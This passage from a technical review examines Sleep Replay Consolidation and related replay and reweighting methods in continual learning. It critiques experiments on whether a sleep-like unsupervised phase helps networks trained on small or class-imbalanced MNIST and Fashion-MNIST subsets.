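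A replay schedule cannot restore a class that has no images left in memory, so memory size limits how much replay can help. When the memory held only 200 images from the imbalanced CIFAR-100, classes disappeared from it completely about 16 times per run, and the deck added just 0.3 points.

### Long-tailed classes that arrive in stages

In long-tailed class-incremental learning, the network must handle forgetting and class imbalance at once. Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, worked on this problem mainly without replay. They made two changes to gradient reweighting, a method that shrinks the gradients of classes that have already had large ones.

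The first concerns distillation, which penalises the network for changing the outputs it gave before the current stage. This protects old classes, but under imbalance it mostly protects the common ones. Sakai and Hotta therefore multiply the distillation weight by the normalised entropy of the class sizes so far, which is 1 when all classes are equal and approaches 0 when one class dominates. The adjustment is mild. For 100 classes whose sizes fall smoothly from 500 to 5, the entropy is about 0.87, so the weight falls by only about an eighth.

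The other change compares each gradient with a running average of earlier gradients to prevent sudden jumps between stages. The published formula adds a tenth of the difference to the current gradient. This would enlarge a jump, so the sign may be a misprint.

On CIFAR-100-LT split into ten stages, with the common classes first and the rare ones last, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.0%. With the classes in random order, it rose from 29.7% to 33.5%. Most of the gain in the random order came from the change to distillation, which alone reached 33.1%. Stabilising the gradients raised accuracy on the rare classes by about 3 points without lowering it on the common ones. Sakai and Hotta report one value per result, with no spread across runs, so the smaller differences in their tables could be due to chance.

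Plain training on all of CIFAR-100-LT at once reaches 37% to 40% accuracy. A network that learns the classes in stages can therefore come within a few percentage points of one trained on all of them together. Most of the remaining shortfall in accuracy is due to class imbalance.

### Classes with few originals

Rehearsal restores old classes because the network once learned them from many images, and a small sample is enough to keep that knowledge in use. The network never had many images of a rare class. If the class has only five training images, a memory with room for 20 per class stores all five. The mismatch between stored and original data, which best predicted forgetting in Tamajo and colleagues' experiments, would then be zero. The network could still fail on most test images, because five images are a poor guide to what the class looks like.

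Generating more examples does not get around this. Barry and Love's method, for example, fits a normal distribution to the activity that a class's images cause in a layer, then samples new patterns from it. Five images define at most four directions of variation, however many units the layer has, so every new pattern is a blend of the same five. Training on these blends may still make the network less sensitive to small differences, as training on altered copies of images does.

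The remaining option is to replay the few originals more often, but the network may then memorise them. Changing fewer weights may help. When Kang and colleagues retrained a network on balanced batches, rare classes did better if only the output layer changed. During sleep, SIESTA retrains nearly the whole network, and Harun and colleagues did not test a version that retrains only the output layer.

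## How the unsupervised sleep phase works

Unlike rehearsal, the noise-driven method, Sleep Replay Consolidation (SRC), needs no stored or generated images. Nearly all the work on it comes from the neuroscientist Maxim Bazhenov's group at the University of California, San Diego.

### The algorithm

The network first trains by ordinary backpropagation, except that its neurons have no bias terms. SRC then turns it into a spiking network. Each neuron keeps a running total of its input, called its voltage, and outputs a spike (a 1) when the voltage passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. SRC multiplies each layer's input by a scale factor so that enough neurons fire. This factor depends on the largest activation seen in training.

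Input pixels spike at random, at rates set by the average training image. A pixel that was bright in most images spikes often, and a pixel that was always black never spikes. After the spikes pass forward through the layers, a weight rises slightly if both the sending and the receiving neuron fired, and falls slightly if only the receiving neuron fired. If the receiving neuron stayed silent, the weight stays the same.

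After a few hundred steps, the program removes the scales and restores the original activation function. The network then classifies images as before, with slightly different weights. This pseudocode follows the version in *Unsupervised Replay Strategies for Continual Learning with Limited Data* (Bazhenov, Dewasurendra and colleagues, 2024).

```
train the network by backpropagation
m = average brightness of each pixel over all training images so far
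v = 0 for every neuron

repeat for T steps:
    S[1] = random spikes, more frequent where m is high
    for each layer l from 2 to the last:
        v[l] = decay * v[l] + scale[l-1] * (W[l] times S[l-1])
        S[l] = 1 where v[l] > threshold[l], otherwise 0
        v[l] = 0 where S[l] = 1
    for each weight from sender i to receiver j:
        if j fired and i fired:          weight = weight + increase
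        if j fired and i did not fire:   weight = weight - decrease

remove the scales and restore the original activation function
```

Bazhenov and colleagues published these settings for networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 365 | 267 |
| Length of a step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Maximum input rate | 211.9 | 465.5 |
| Extra factor on the scales | 15.5 | 23.7 |
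| Thresholds (hidden 1, hidden 2, output) | 24.3, 5.08, 18.42 | 22.60, 14.93, 23.05 |
| Voltage decay | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Increase | 0.000749 | 0.000495 |
| Decrease | 0.000187 | 0.000272 |

In an example with the MNIST settings, a neuron in the second hidden layer has four senders, A to D, with weights of 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, and the scale is 10 (the weights and the scale are invented).

| Step | Senders that fire | Voltage | Spike? | A | B | C | D |
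|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 4.00 | no | 0.300000 | 0.100000 | −0.050000 | 0.020000 |
| 2 | A | 6.88 | yes | 0.300749 | 0.099813 | −0.050187 | 0.019813 |
| 3 | A, B | 4.01 | no | 0.300749 | 0.099813 | −0.050187 | 0.019813 |
| 4 | A, B | 7.89 | yes | 0.301498 | 0.100562 | −0.050374 | 0.019626 |

In step 1 the input is 10 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 4, which is below the threshold of 5.08, so the neuron doesn't fire and the weights don't change. In step 2 the voltage is 0.97 × 4 + 10 × 0.3 = 6.88, so the neuron fires and its voltage returns to 0. B's weight falls in that step, even though B's earlier spike helped raise the voltage, because the rule counts only spikes from the current step. The weights from C and D fall every time the neuron fires.

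The two step sizes determine which weights can grow. If a sender fires on a share p of the occasions when the receiver fires, its weight changes on average by

p × increase − (1 − p) × decrease,

which is positive only if p is above decrease ÷ (increase + decrease). That is 20% for MNIST and 35% for Fashion-MNIST. A pixel with an average brightness of one half would spike on only about 11% of steps for MNIST and 23% for Fashion-MNIST, if the input rate and the step length combine in the usual way. Its weight therefore falls unless the pixel helps to drive the neuron and so tends to spike when the neuron does. Most weights from the image to the first hidden layer should shrink under these settings, whatever the network has learned.

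The settings have changed over time. The first version of the method, in *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Artificial Neural Networks* (Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues, 2019), used an increase of 0.0197 and a decrease of 0.0016 for MNIST, which put the break-even point at about 8%. The size of each change also depended on the current weight.

### Data requirements

SRC stores only the average training image and the largest activation in each layer, and neither grows with the number of classes. The average image may not be essential, since Tadros and colleagues report partial recovery with input rates that do not depend on past data. They estimate that a sleep phase takes about as much computation as training on one more task.

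The learning rule is unsupervised, but choosing its settings takes labelled images. Tadros and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of settings and recombines the best ones, to find settings that gave high accuracy on the training set. Bazhenov and colleagues selected settings for accuracy on a separate validation set. The need for labels matters most when data are scarce, because the network could have trained on the labelled images used for tuning.

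The tuning also gives SRC an advantage over a network with no correction. By adjusting about ten numbers, a genetic algorithm can find the amount of weakening that best balances the network's predictions on the validation images. A fairer comparison would be with a logit shift whose strength is tuned on the same images. However, Bazhenov and colleagues used one set of settings per dataset instead of tuning SRC separately for scarce data, imbalanced data and sequential training.

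### Why noise could bring back a class

Neither the noise nor the average image shows any particular digit, so whatever SRC recovers must already be in the weights. Tadros and colleagues argue that noise tends to activate the pathways that training strengthened, so the firing patterns during sleep reflect what the network has learned.

Krishnan and colleagues worked through a minimal case. Their network had 10 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It learned one pattern for category 1, then one for category 2, and the two patterns overlapped in five of the ten inputs. Some hidden neurons fired only for pattern 1, some only for pattern 2, and some for both. Let

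- u be the amount by which the neurons unique to pattern 1 favour output 1 over output 2, and
- s be the amount by which the shared neurons favour output 2 over output 1.

The network classifies pattern 1 correctly if u is greater than s. Training on pattern 2 does not change the output weights of the neurons unique to pattern 1, because those neurons are inactive and backpropagation adjusts only weights from active neurons. It changes the shared neurons' weights in favour of output 2. So s grows while u stays the same, and the network forgot pattern 1 in 78 of 100 trials.

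Sleep can reverse this by making shared neurons respond to only one of the patterns. A shared neuron usually has a negative weight from at least one input. Sleep tends to make that weight more negative, until the neuron no longer fires for the pattern that contains the input. In most trials no shared neurons were left after sleep, so s was zero and the intact u determined the answer. Shared neurons survived only when the unique neurons' output weights had been almost zero from the start. Those networks had relied entirely on shared neurons, so sleep had nothing to recover.

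The same reasoning suggests that sleep could help a class that was always rare if some hidden neurons respond only to that class. For example, if 8s are rare, a network might have a few hidden neurons that respond only to 8s and many that respond to every digit but favour the common ones. Weakening the neurons that respond to every digit could then allow the network to recognise 8s.

### Four small images

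Tadros and colleagues studied how the sleep phase affects individual weights in a network with only an input and an output layer. The network had to tell apart four black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, which it learned as two tasks of two images each. The images overlapped, and the researchers varied the number of shared pixels.

The network learned both tasks when the overlap was fewer than 12 pixels. When the overlap was 12 or more, training on task 2 made the network label every image as one of the task-2 images, and accuracy on all four images stayed at 50%. A sleep phase after task 2 restored task 1 for overlaps of 12 to 16 pixels.

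When the two tasks shared 14 pixels, training on task 1 strengthened the weights from task-1 pixels to the task-1 outputs and made their weights to the task-2 outputs negative. Training on task 2 then strengthened the weights from the shared pixels to the task-2 outputs. When the network was given a task-1 image again, the shared pixels activated the task-2 outputs more strongly than the image's unique pixels activated the correct output.

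Sleep mainly changed the weights from the pixels unique to task 1 to the task-2 outputs, making them negative. The task-2 outputs had strong weights, so they fired in response to noise. The pixels unique to task 1 did not drive these outputs and were often silent when the outputs fired, so the learning rule reduced the weights between them.

A simplified calculation shows that lowering some weights during sleep can be enough to reverse forgetting. In Krishnan and colleagues' version of the task, each image has 25 lit pixels. If the two tasks share 14 of them and each relevant weight is 0.1, a task-1 image sends 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 to its own output through its unique pixels and 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 to a task-2 output through the shared ones, so the network misclassifies it. If sleep lowers the weights from the 11 unique pixels to the task-2 output from 0 to −0.05, that output receives only 1.4 − 0.55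 = 0.85, and the network classifies the image correctly. Before sleep, forgetting begins at 13 shared pixels with these weights, close to the 12 that Tadros and colleagues observed.

The task-1 outputs never fired during sleep, so the weights leading to them stayed the same. The network recovered the old task only because sleep reduced the cross-talk from old pixels to new outputs.

### Hidden layers in larger networks

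Tadros and colleagues examined the hidden layers of a larger network that learned 0s and 1s, went through a sleep phase, learned 2s and 3s, and went through a second sleep phase. Before the second sleep phase, the network labelled every image 2 or 3, and its hidden activity was almost as strongly correlated between different digits as between images of the same digit. Afterward, the correlation between different digits was near zero, while images of the same digit still produced similar activity. Each image also activated fewer neurons. Krishnan and colleagues had found a similar drop in correlation between digits in their earlier MNIST network.

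In each hidden layer, they also compared the input to the 100 neurons that responded most strongly to one task's digits with the input to the 100 that responded most strongly to the other's. In the first layer, sleep reduced the input to both groups, but more for the neurons that responded to 2s and 3s. In the second layer, the input to the neurons for 2s and 3s fell, while the input to the neurons for 0s and 1s rose.

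Bazhenov and colleagues recorded activity during sleep in networks trained on small samples of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Neurons fired in both hidden layers but never in the output layer. Because a weight changes only when its receiving neuron fires, sleep left the output weights unchanged. Any gain in accuracy from sleep therefore came from changes in the hidden layers, whereas classifier retraining changes only the output layer.

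Hidden activity also declined as the phase went on, especially in the second hidden layer, although the input rate stayed constant. A few weights rose, and most of the rest fell. Counting the lowered weights overstates the change, because the count includes weights from corner pixels, which are black in every digit. Those weights fall every time the receiving neuron fires, but they don't affect how the network classifies ordinary digits.

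Even with a silent output layer, sleep could lower a favoured class's logit on every image without making the hidden layers better at distinguishing the digits. These networks have no bias constants, so they can favour a class on every image only through hidden neurons that fire for nearly every image. If sleep quiets some of those neurons, the effect is much like subtracting a constant from the favoured class's logit.

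### Models of the sleeping brain

SRC grew out of simulations of the brain, and some of those simulations give better evidence of replay. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) modelled the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Each memory was a sequence in which five groups of ten neurons, labelled A to E, fired in a set order. The network learned the sequence from A to E and then its reverse, using the same neurons.

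The longer the network trained on the reverse sequence, the worse it recalled the original, and after 400 seconds its recall had returned to the untrained level. In the main experiment the researchers stopped this training at 300 seconds and then simulated slow-wave sleep, a deep stage in which the cortex alternates between bursts of activity and silence. The model received no input during sleep, yet it recalled both sequences better afterwards.

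Many pairs of neurons were connected in both directions, and each of the two sequences needed a different direction to be strong. Sleep strengthened one connection in most pairs and weakened the other, so each of those pairs supported only one sequence. The number of working two-way connections fell to about 15% of what it had been after training. González and colleagues conclude that sleep must come before new training has completely erased the old sequence. They also simulated a sequence the network had practised too little to recall reliably, and recall improved after sleep.

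Their evidence that individual connections replayed the sequences is partly circular. They counted a connection as replayed in a burst of activity if the spike timing would have strengthened it under a rule like the one the model used for learning. They then found that connections replayed in more bursts strengthened more, which is close to true by definition. The evidence from improved recall does not have this problem.

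Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, used a simpler network that steered a simulated animal towards rewarded patterns of food and away from punished ones. Chance performance was 0.5. The network scored 0.70 on the first task, but training on a second task reduced this to 0.52. When short periods of sleep alternated with training on the second task, the network ended with scores of 0.70 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

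They also tested whether a network could learn a task from the noise alone. They alternated training an untrained network on task 1 with sleep that used firing rates copied from a network that had learned task 2. The network learned task 1, but its performance on task 2 stayed at its starting level. In another test, every hidden neuron received noise at the same rate, and sleep worked about as well as before. The protection therefore came from what the network's weights already contained.

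Freezing the weights most relevant to the old task did not work as well as sleep. Freezing the top 10% preserved the old task but stopped the network from learning the new one, and freezing the top 5% gave only modest results on both.

These models support the general idea of SRC more than its details. In the foraging network, sleep changed the weights leading to the output layer, but those weights did not change in the networks trained on small samples. Sleep also came in short periods between bouts of training, before the new task could overwrite the old one. SRC usually runs after a whole stage of training, when more of the old knowledge may already be gone.

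### Replay or pruning

Tadros and colleagues describe SRC as replay, in which noise reactivates stored patterns and the learning rule strengthens them. SRC may instead work mainly by pruning. Each time a neuron fires, its connections from silent neurons weaken, so the neurons that fire most probably lose the most weight. In the experiment with digits 0 to 3, the neurons for 2s and 3s fired more during sleep than those for 0s and 1s. Weakening the neurons that fire most would reduce the bias towards 2s and 3s, the newer digits, without reactivating any memory of the old ones.

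The toy network's results favour pruning as the explanation, since the network recovered task 1 even though the task-1 outputs never fired. Bazhenov and colleagues also attribute their gains to suppressing incorrect signals. They suggest that a network trained on few images learns features that occur in only a few of them, and that sleep makes it less sensitive to those features.

The effects of pruning also appear in networks that have no lost accuracy to recover. In *Slumbering to Precision*, Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) applied SRC to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, changing only the top fully connected layers. On CIFAR-100, most weights fell, and the share of neurons active for a given image dropped from 82–90% to 67–81%. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the network's confidence matched its accuracy better.

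In most of these networks, sleep also spread the predicted probabilities more evenly over the classes. In an ImageNet network with added layers, the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, rose from 0.78 to 1.44, while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.9%. A standard GoogLeNet has only one fully connected layer, so SRC's changes act directly on the logits. Its accuracy fell much more, from 69.7% to 60.1%.

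However, SRC does more than shrink everything equally. It raised the network's confidence on some images and lowered it on others, while temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, could only lower confidence or leave it unchanged in the same test. Delanois and colleagues say there is still no full theory of how replay and local learning change deep networks.

Tadros and colleagues' main evidence for replay is that digit-specific neurons fired more during sleep than randomly chosen neurons, even when the input was completely random. But they selected the digit-specific neurons because they fired most for digits, and a neuron with large incoming weights will often fire a lot for noise too. Firing rates alone therefore cannot distinguish replay of a "0" from general activity in neurons with large weights. A better test would be whether the neurons that respond to 0s tend to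 fire together during sleep.

The rise in input to the old digits' neurons in the second hidden layer is harder to explain by pruning. But it could still occur without any weight getting stronger, if sleep silenced first-layer neurons that had been inhibiting the old digits' neurons.

Replay and pruning may happen together in the brain. Hayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which replay during sleep increased the activity of neurons related to a task and decreased the activity of unrelated ones. One hypothesis in neuroscience is that sleep weakens connections overall to offset their growth during the day. When González and colleagues biased their model's learning rule towards weakening, total connection strength fell, but some connections still grew stronger and became specific to a single sequence.

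The evidence so far suggests that SRC recovers lost classes more through pruning than through replay. A direct test would be to run the sleep phase with weight increases switched off. If the lost classes still came back, strengthening old memories could not be the cause.

In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), who work outside the San Diego group, describe the benefit of such an offline phase as a correction of bias. Their network replays stored images while it processes new ones, so its output layer receives the correction continuously. Tadros and colleagues similarly call SRC a "symmetry-correcting" mechanism for weights that favour the latest task.

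If that is the main effect, SRC should help a rare class only when some hidden neurons already respond specifically to it, and a simple logit shift should produce some of the same gain.

### Sleep and weakly learned material in people

Tadros and colleagues found that SRC greatly helped an undertrained network but had no effect on a well-trained one or slightly lowered its accuracy. They compare this with a 2017 human study by Rångtell and colleagues, in which good learners of a skill gained less after sleep than poor learners. This would be encouraging for rare classes if sleep generally helped most with whatever was learned least well, but psychologists have not settled whether it does.

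The human result is also weaker support than it seems. The study's title refers to consolidation "across both sleep and wakefulness", which suggests the link between learning and later gains is not specific to sleep. Some of the pattern could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on a first test tend to improve on the next one, whether or not they sleep in between.

Other studies suggest that sleep matters for learning skills, but not that it matters most for weak ones. According to González and colleagues, people spent longer in non-REM sleep after learning a motor task, and those who got more of it improved more at tapping a sequence with their fingers. Depriving people of non-REM sleep reduced their improvement at following a moving target, but depriving them of REM sleep did not. These results don't fit well with SRC, which Tadros and colleagues modelled on REM sleep. They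 cite research by McDevitt and colleagues to support a role for REM sleep in consolidating skills.

Tadros and colleagues predict that the chemical changes that accompany sleep promote stronger memories and allow weaker ones to fade. A network trained on only sixty images of the digit 8 has a weak memory of that rare class, so this kind of sleep might erase it.

Comparing people who learn a skill well with people who learn it badly is also a poor guide to what happens to a rare class. A closer parallel would be to take one person who has practised nine skills often and a tenth only a few times, then test whether sleep improves the tenth more than the others and whether it makes the others worse.

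## Experiments: the sleep phase on small and imbalanced training sets

The only direct tests of SRC on classes with few training images come from two papers by the same four researchers. *Sleep-Like Unsupervised Replay Improves Performance When Data Are Limited or Unbalanced* (Bazhenov, Dewasurendra and colleagues, 2024) is a two-page student abstract that reports the first results. Their longer conference paper gives most of the detail, including the algorithm and settings described above. Anthony Bazhenov, first author on both, is a different person from Maxim Bazhenov, whose group developed SRC. The papers share a network design, datasets and most of their results, so they amount to one study.

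### The training sets

Bazhenov and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and no bias terms, about 2.4 million weights in total. They trained it for 5 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.06, 25% dropout and a separate yes/no loss for each of the ten outputs. They measured its accuracy before and after the sleep phase, then fine-tuned it for one epoch on the same training images at a learning rate of 0.02 and tested it again.

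The experiments used random subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST containing between 0.1% and 100% of the training images, with ten trials for each size. A random draw of 60 digits would typically include from 2 to 10 of each, so each subset contained exactly the same number of images from every class. Each class makes up one tenth of every subset, so class frequency cannot explain why the network loses some classes and keeps others.

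The size of the subset also determines how much training the network gets. The counts below assume batches of 64 images, the size Bazhenov and colleagues report for their sequential experiments.

| Share of MNIST | Images | Images per digit | Weight updates in 5 epochs | Weight updates in 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 600 | 60 | 50 | 500 |
| 3% | 1,800 | 180 | 145 | 1,450 |
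| 10% | 6,000 | 600 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 6,000 | 4,690 | 46,900 |

A network trained on 3% of the data makes about 32 times fewer updates than one trained on all of it. If it does badly, the cause could be too few images or too few updates.

### Which classes came back

Accuracy was over 90% on both datasets with the full data. It fell steeply on small subsets, and the sleep phase recovered part of the loss. In the short paper, Bazhenov and colleagues report a gain of 20 to 30% for subsets between 0.5% and 10% of the data. These are evidently percentage points, judging by the results for the 3% subset.

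| | MNIST, 3% | Fashion-MNIST, 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy before sleep | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Overall accuracy after sleep | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Recognised before sleep | 0 (0.99), 3 (0.51), 8 (0.71), 9 (0.87) | T-shirts, shirts, bags, ankle boots |
| Clear gains after sleep | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | pullovers, dresses, coats, sneakers |
| In neither list | 5 | trousers, sandals |

The four digits recognised before sleep account for nearly all of the 0.32, so the network got only about 2% of the other six right, labelling those images 0, 8 or 9. Adding up the counts, more than eight in ten of all its predictions were one of these three labels, although only three in ten of the test images were. At most about 30% of the images it labelled this way were labelled correctly. So the network hardly recognised even its best digits, and it got 99% of the 0s right largely because it labelled so many images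 0.

After sleep, the network predicted the other digits much more often. If it kept its accuracy on 0, 3, 8 and 9 and still missed the 5s, its overall accuracy of 0.60 implies an average of about 57% on the five recovered digits, or more if accuracy on any of the original four fell. This is a large improvement on digits where the network had been close to useless, and the sleep phase used no labels.

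The short paper has a similar example, also with 3% of MNIST. The network labelled the 0s, 2s, 5s and 6s as 0 before sleep, and classified the 0s, 2s and 6s correctly afterwards. The 5s are again missing from the list of recovered digits.

The network missed the 1s and the trousers, which are usually the easiest digit and the easiest item of clothing to classify. Most classifiers do worst on shirts, which look like T-shirts, pullovers and coats, but this network did well on them, presumably because it used the label "shirt" too freely. Since every class had the same number of training images, this suggests that the losses came from the random starting weights and an early stage of training, when a small advantage for one logit can decide the label of thousands of images. Checking whether different trials lose different classes would test this explanation. Bazhenov and colleagues don't say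 whether their matrices describe one network or an average over ten.

They conclude that SRC "proportionally aids under-performing classes". This is true of these matrices but partly inevitable, because a class at 2% can hardly get worse and a class at 99% can hardly improve. Almost any disturbance that stopped the network from favouring three labels would help the weak classes most.

### The cost with more data

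When networks were trained on more than about 10% of the data, sleep lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. Bazhenov and colleagues call this decrease "slight", but if the figures are percentage points, a network with 92% accuracy that loses 12 points makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

One epoch of fine-tuning on the original images recovered most of the lost performance. With large subsets, the sleep phase therefore lowers performance and fine-tuning roughly restores it, so there is no reason to use the procedure. With small subsets, fine-tuning confounds the comparison, because the fine-tuned network has had six epochs of supervised training and the baseline five. A fair control would give the baseline the same extra epoch without the sleep phase.

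Some of the loss may come from the sleep settings rather than the method. Bazhenov and colleagues used the same settings for every subset size, and weight changes that help a barely trained network could easily be too strong for a well-trained one. When Delanois and colleagues later tuned SRC separately for each of eight fully trained networks, accuracy fell by less than a point in all but one. They also point out that one can check accuracy after the offline phase and keep the original network if it was better. This check requires labelled images held out from training, which are scarce in the cases where SRC should help most.

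### One class made rare

The experiment on rare classes starts from a balanced 10% subset of MNIST, with about 600 images of each digit. Bazhenov and colleagues then kept between 10% and 100% of one digit's images and all the images of the other nine. The most extreme case, with 60 images of one digit and 600 of each of the others, is the example training set from the theory section. With that training set, about half of the batches would contain no image of the rare digit.

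They trained a network on each of these sets, ran the sleep phase, and recorded accuracy on the reduced digit before and after. The results form a grid with a row for each digit and a column for each degree of reduction.

Most digits gained from sleep over at least part of the range of reductions, but digit 8 did not improve overall. Only a few cells in the grid show a loss. The size of the gain and the reductions at which it appeared varied between digits. Bazhenov and colleagues report similar results on Fashion-MNIST but do not show them.

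The accuracies before sleep are strange because the network did well on 0s only when it trained on more than 70 to 80% of them. Cutting the 0s from 600 to around 450 was enough to hurt its accuracy on them, though that is an imbalance of only 4 to 3. Such an imbalance lowers the logit for 0 by about 0.3, which should matter only for images where the evidence for a 0 is already very weak. Buda and colleagues found MNIST far more tolerant of imbalance than this.

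The results for digit 5 are even stranger. Accuracy on 5s was very low even in the column with no reduction, where the network had all 600 of them and no digit was rare. So the network was already doing badly on 5s for some other reason before any images were removed.

The column with no reduction is a control, because any gain there cannot be due to rarity. If sleep raised accuracy on 2s by 30 points both when they were rare and when they were not, it would have repaired the same general weakness each time. The benefit specific to a rare class is the difference between the two gains, which Bazhenov and colleagues do not discuss.

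Each cell gives one accuracy before sleep and one after, with no measure of spread. Accuracy on a single digit could vary a lot with the random seed in a network this unstable, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

Digit 8 may have failed to gain because the network already predicted it too often. The 3% network favoured three labels, including 8, although the rare-class networks trained on more data and may have favoured others. If sleep mainly takes predictions away from favoured labels, one would expect a favoured digit to show a loss.

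The imbalance also affects SRC's sleep phase, which is driven by the average training image. A digit with 60 images out of 5,460 contributes only 1.1% to that average, against 11% for each of the others. Pixels that matter mostly for the rare digit therefore spike less often, so sleep tends to weaken the connections from them. This probably hurts the rare class only modestly, because digits share most of their pixels. Averaging the ten class means instead would remove the effect with almost no extra computation.

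### A very weak starting network

An accuracy of 0.32 from 1,800 balanced digits is very low for MNIST. In the small-sample results described earlier, a support vector machine on raw pixels got about 85% from 300 images. Wizwand's leaderboard *Semi-supervised classification on MNIST 1000 labels* lists a plain neural network with an 8.73% error rate, or 91.3% accuracy, from 1,000 labelled images. Even after sleep, Bazhenov and colleagues' network was about 25 percentage points less accurate than the support vector machine, which had a sixth of the data.

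They report accuracy on the full dataset only as "over 90%", which could describe a good network or a mediocre one. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), even simple models pass 95% on MNIST.

Large networks can cope with small samples of MNIST, although Bazhenov and colleagues present the problem as one of overfitting, in which a network with far more weights than images learns accidental details. In *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024), convolutional networks with at least 11 million weights were trained on subsets of MNIST ranging from 10 images to the full 60,000. Training continued until each network made no errors on its training images, and test errors fell quickly to very low values.

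The network in the sleep experiments probably underfit its training images rather than overfitting them. After 145 updates, it was likely still misclassifying most of them. Training accuracy would settle the question, but the long paper does not include it.

The choice of loss may have slowed training further, because with a yes/no loss every output has to fall at first, even on balanced data. By default, standard software averages this loss over the ten outputs as well as the batch, which makes each step about ten times smaller than if it summed over the outputs. If Bazhenov and colleagues kept that default, their learning rate of 0.06 was effectively quite low, and the network would have learned very little in 145 steps.

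In that case, the hidden layers may not have been the main problem. Even with random weights, a wide hidden layer keeps enough information about a digit image for a well-trained output layer to recognise most digits. A linear probe on the network before sleep would show how much class information the hidden layers already held, and would probably score far above 0.32.

### Longer training

Bazhenov and colleagues addressed part of this objection by repeating the experiments with 10 and 50 epochs. Longer training raised the baseline on small subsets, but sleep still improved on it. This is the best evidence in either paper that sleep does more than make up for unfinished training.

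The strength of this evidence depends on which subsets still gained from sleep and by how much, but the paper describes the result only in words. Fifty epochs on 3% of the data give 1,450 updates, about as many as five epochs on 31%, where sleep already lowered accuracy. If sleep still helped after 50 epochs on 3%, the number of updates can't fully explain the gain, and sleep would seem to help networks that have few images. But if the remaining gains were mostly on the smallest subsets, unfinished training would still be enough to explain them, because 50 epochs on 60 images are only 50 updates.

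A fixed number of epochs is the wrong control because some subsets need more training than others. A fair baseline would stop when the network has learned its training images, or when its accuracy on validation images stops rising. Bazhenov and colleagues already had validation images, which they used to tune the sleep phase.

The long paper describes SRC as moving the transition from low to high accuracy towards smaller training sets, which seems a fair description of the curves. But training the baseline for more epochs moved its transition in the same direction, and the practical question is whether sleep moves it further than good ordinary training does.

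### Tuning and missing comparisons

Bazhenov and colleagues report that the settings they tuned on the validation set also worked on the test set, but they do not give the size of the validation set or say which training subsets they used for tuning. A validation set of 1,800 labelled images would have been as large as the whole 3% training set. They describe no similar search for the baseline's learning rate or number of epochs.

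Tuning is even harder for a rare class. With 60 validation images of the digit 8 and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is more than 6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on 8s reliably therefore takes more validation images of 8s than the most imbalanced training set had, and anyone with that many would do better to train on some of them.

In the introduction to the long paper, Bazhenov and colleagues mention augmentation, pretraining and other remedies for small datasets, but they do not compare SRC with any of them. They also leave out resampling, loss weights and logit adjustment, the standard remedies for imbalance.

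The two experiments need different baselines. On balanced subsets, subtracting the log prior does not change the predictions, because every class has the same prior. The baseline there would have to fit a constant for each class on the validation images, which means choosing ten numbers, about as many as the sleep phase has settings. *Prior2Posterior* gives a version of this correction that needs no labels, estimating a network's effective prior from its own predictions. For the 3% network, this would greatly lower the logits for classes 0, 8 and 9.

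In the rare-class experiment, the log prior is the obvious first thing to try. It might not be enough, since the network was failing on 5s even without imbalance. In that case, the next thing to try would be a fitted constant.

SRC could still do better than fitted constants in such a comparison. In these networks it changed the hidden layers but not the output layer, so it can in principle do things that no constant can, such as separating 4s from 9s. If fitted constants took the 3% network from 0.32 to 0.58, the sleep phase would have added almost nothing. If they took it only to 0.40, most of the gain would have to come from better hidden activity, which would be a much more interesting result than the one in the papers.

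### Whether the other classes kept their accuracy

In the short paper, Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that sleep raised accuracy on under-represented classes "while preserving accuracy on well-trained classes". The grid supports the gain on under-represented classes but provides very little evidence that accuracy on well-trained classes was preserved.

The grid reports accuracy only for the digit whose images they removed, not for the other nine digits in the same network. A gain of 40 points on one digit is about 400 more correct test images, while a loss of 5 points on each of the other nine would be about 450 fewer. Every cell could therefore show a gain while overall accuracy fell. The grid also omits precision on the rare digit.

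The column with no reduction is the closest to complete, because all ten of its cells are for networks trained on the same balanced mix.

The balanced subsets offer mixed, indirect evidence on whether sleep harms well-trained classes. In the short paper's example, the network still classified 0s correctly after sleep, so a strong class can survive. But sleep began to lower overall accuracy at about 10% of the data, and the rare-class experiment uses exactly that amount for the nine digits that keep all their images. One would therefore expect the well-trained classes to start losing accuracy in that experiment.

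The later, longer paper makes a more cautious claim, that SRC helps the weaker classes and gives "a more class balanced model", which the 3% matrices support. But a network can become more balanced by getting worse at its best classes. All ten per-class accuracies before and after sleep, for even one of the imbalanced training sets, would be enough to show how much accuracy, if any, the best classes lose.

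### Follow-up work

No other group seems to have repeated the rare-class experiment, and the original researchers have since studied other questions. *Not Just After One* (Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan, 2026) uses the same 1,200-unit design and yes/no loss on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only for tasks learned in sequence. Delanois and colleagues cite the 2024 results as evidence that sleep helps when data are limited, but they study how well the confidence of fully trained networks matches their accuracy.

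Researchers outside the group have also focused on forgetting. Zhang and colleagues list the main methods derived from the noise-driven phase, including versions for spiking networks and for networks that learn without ordinary backpropagation, and all of them are meant to restore performance on old tasks.

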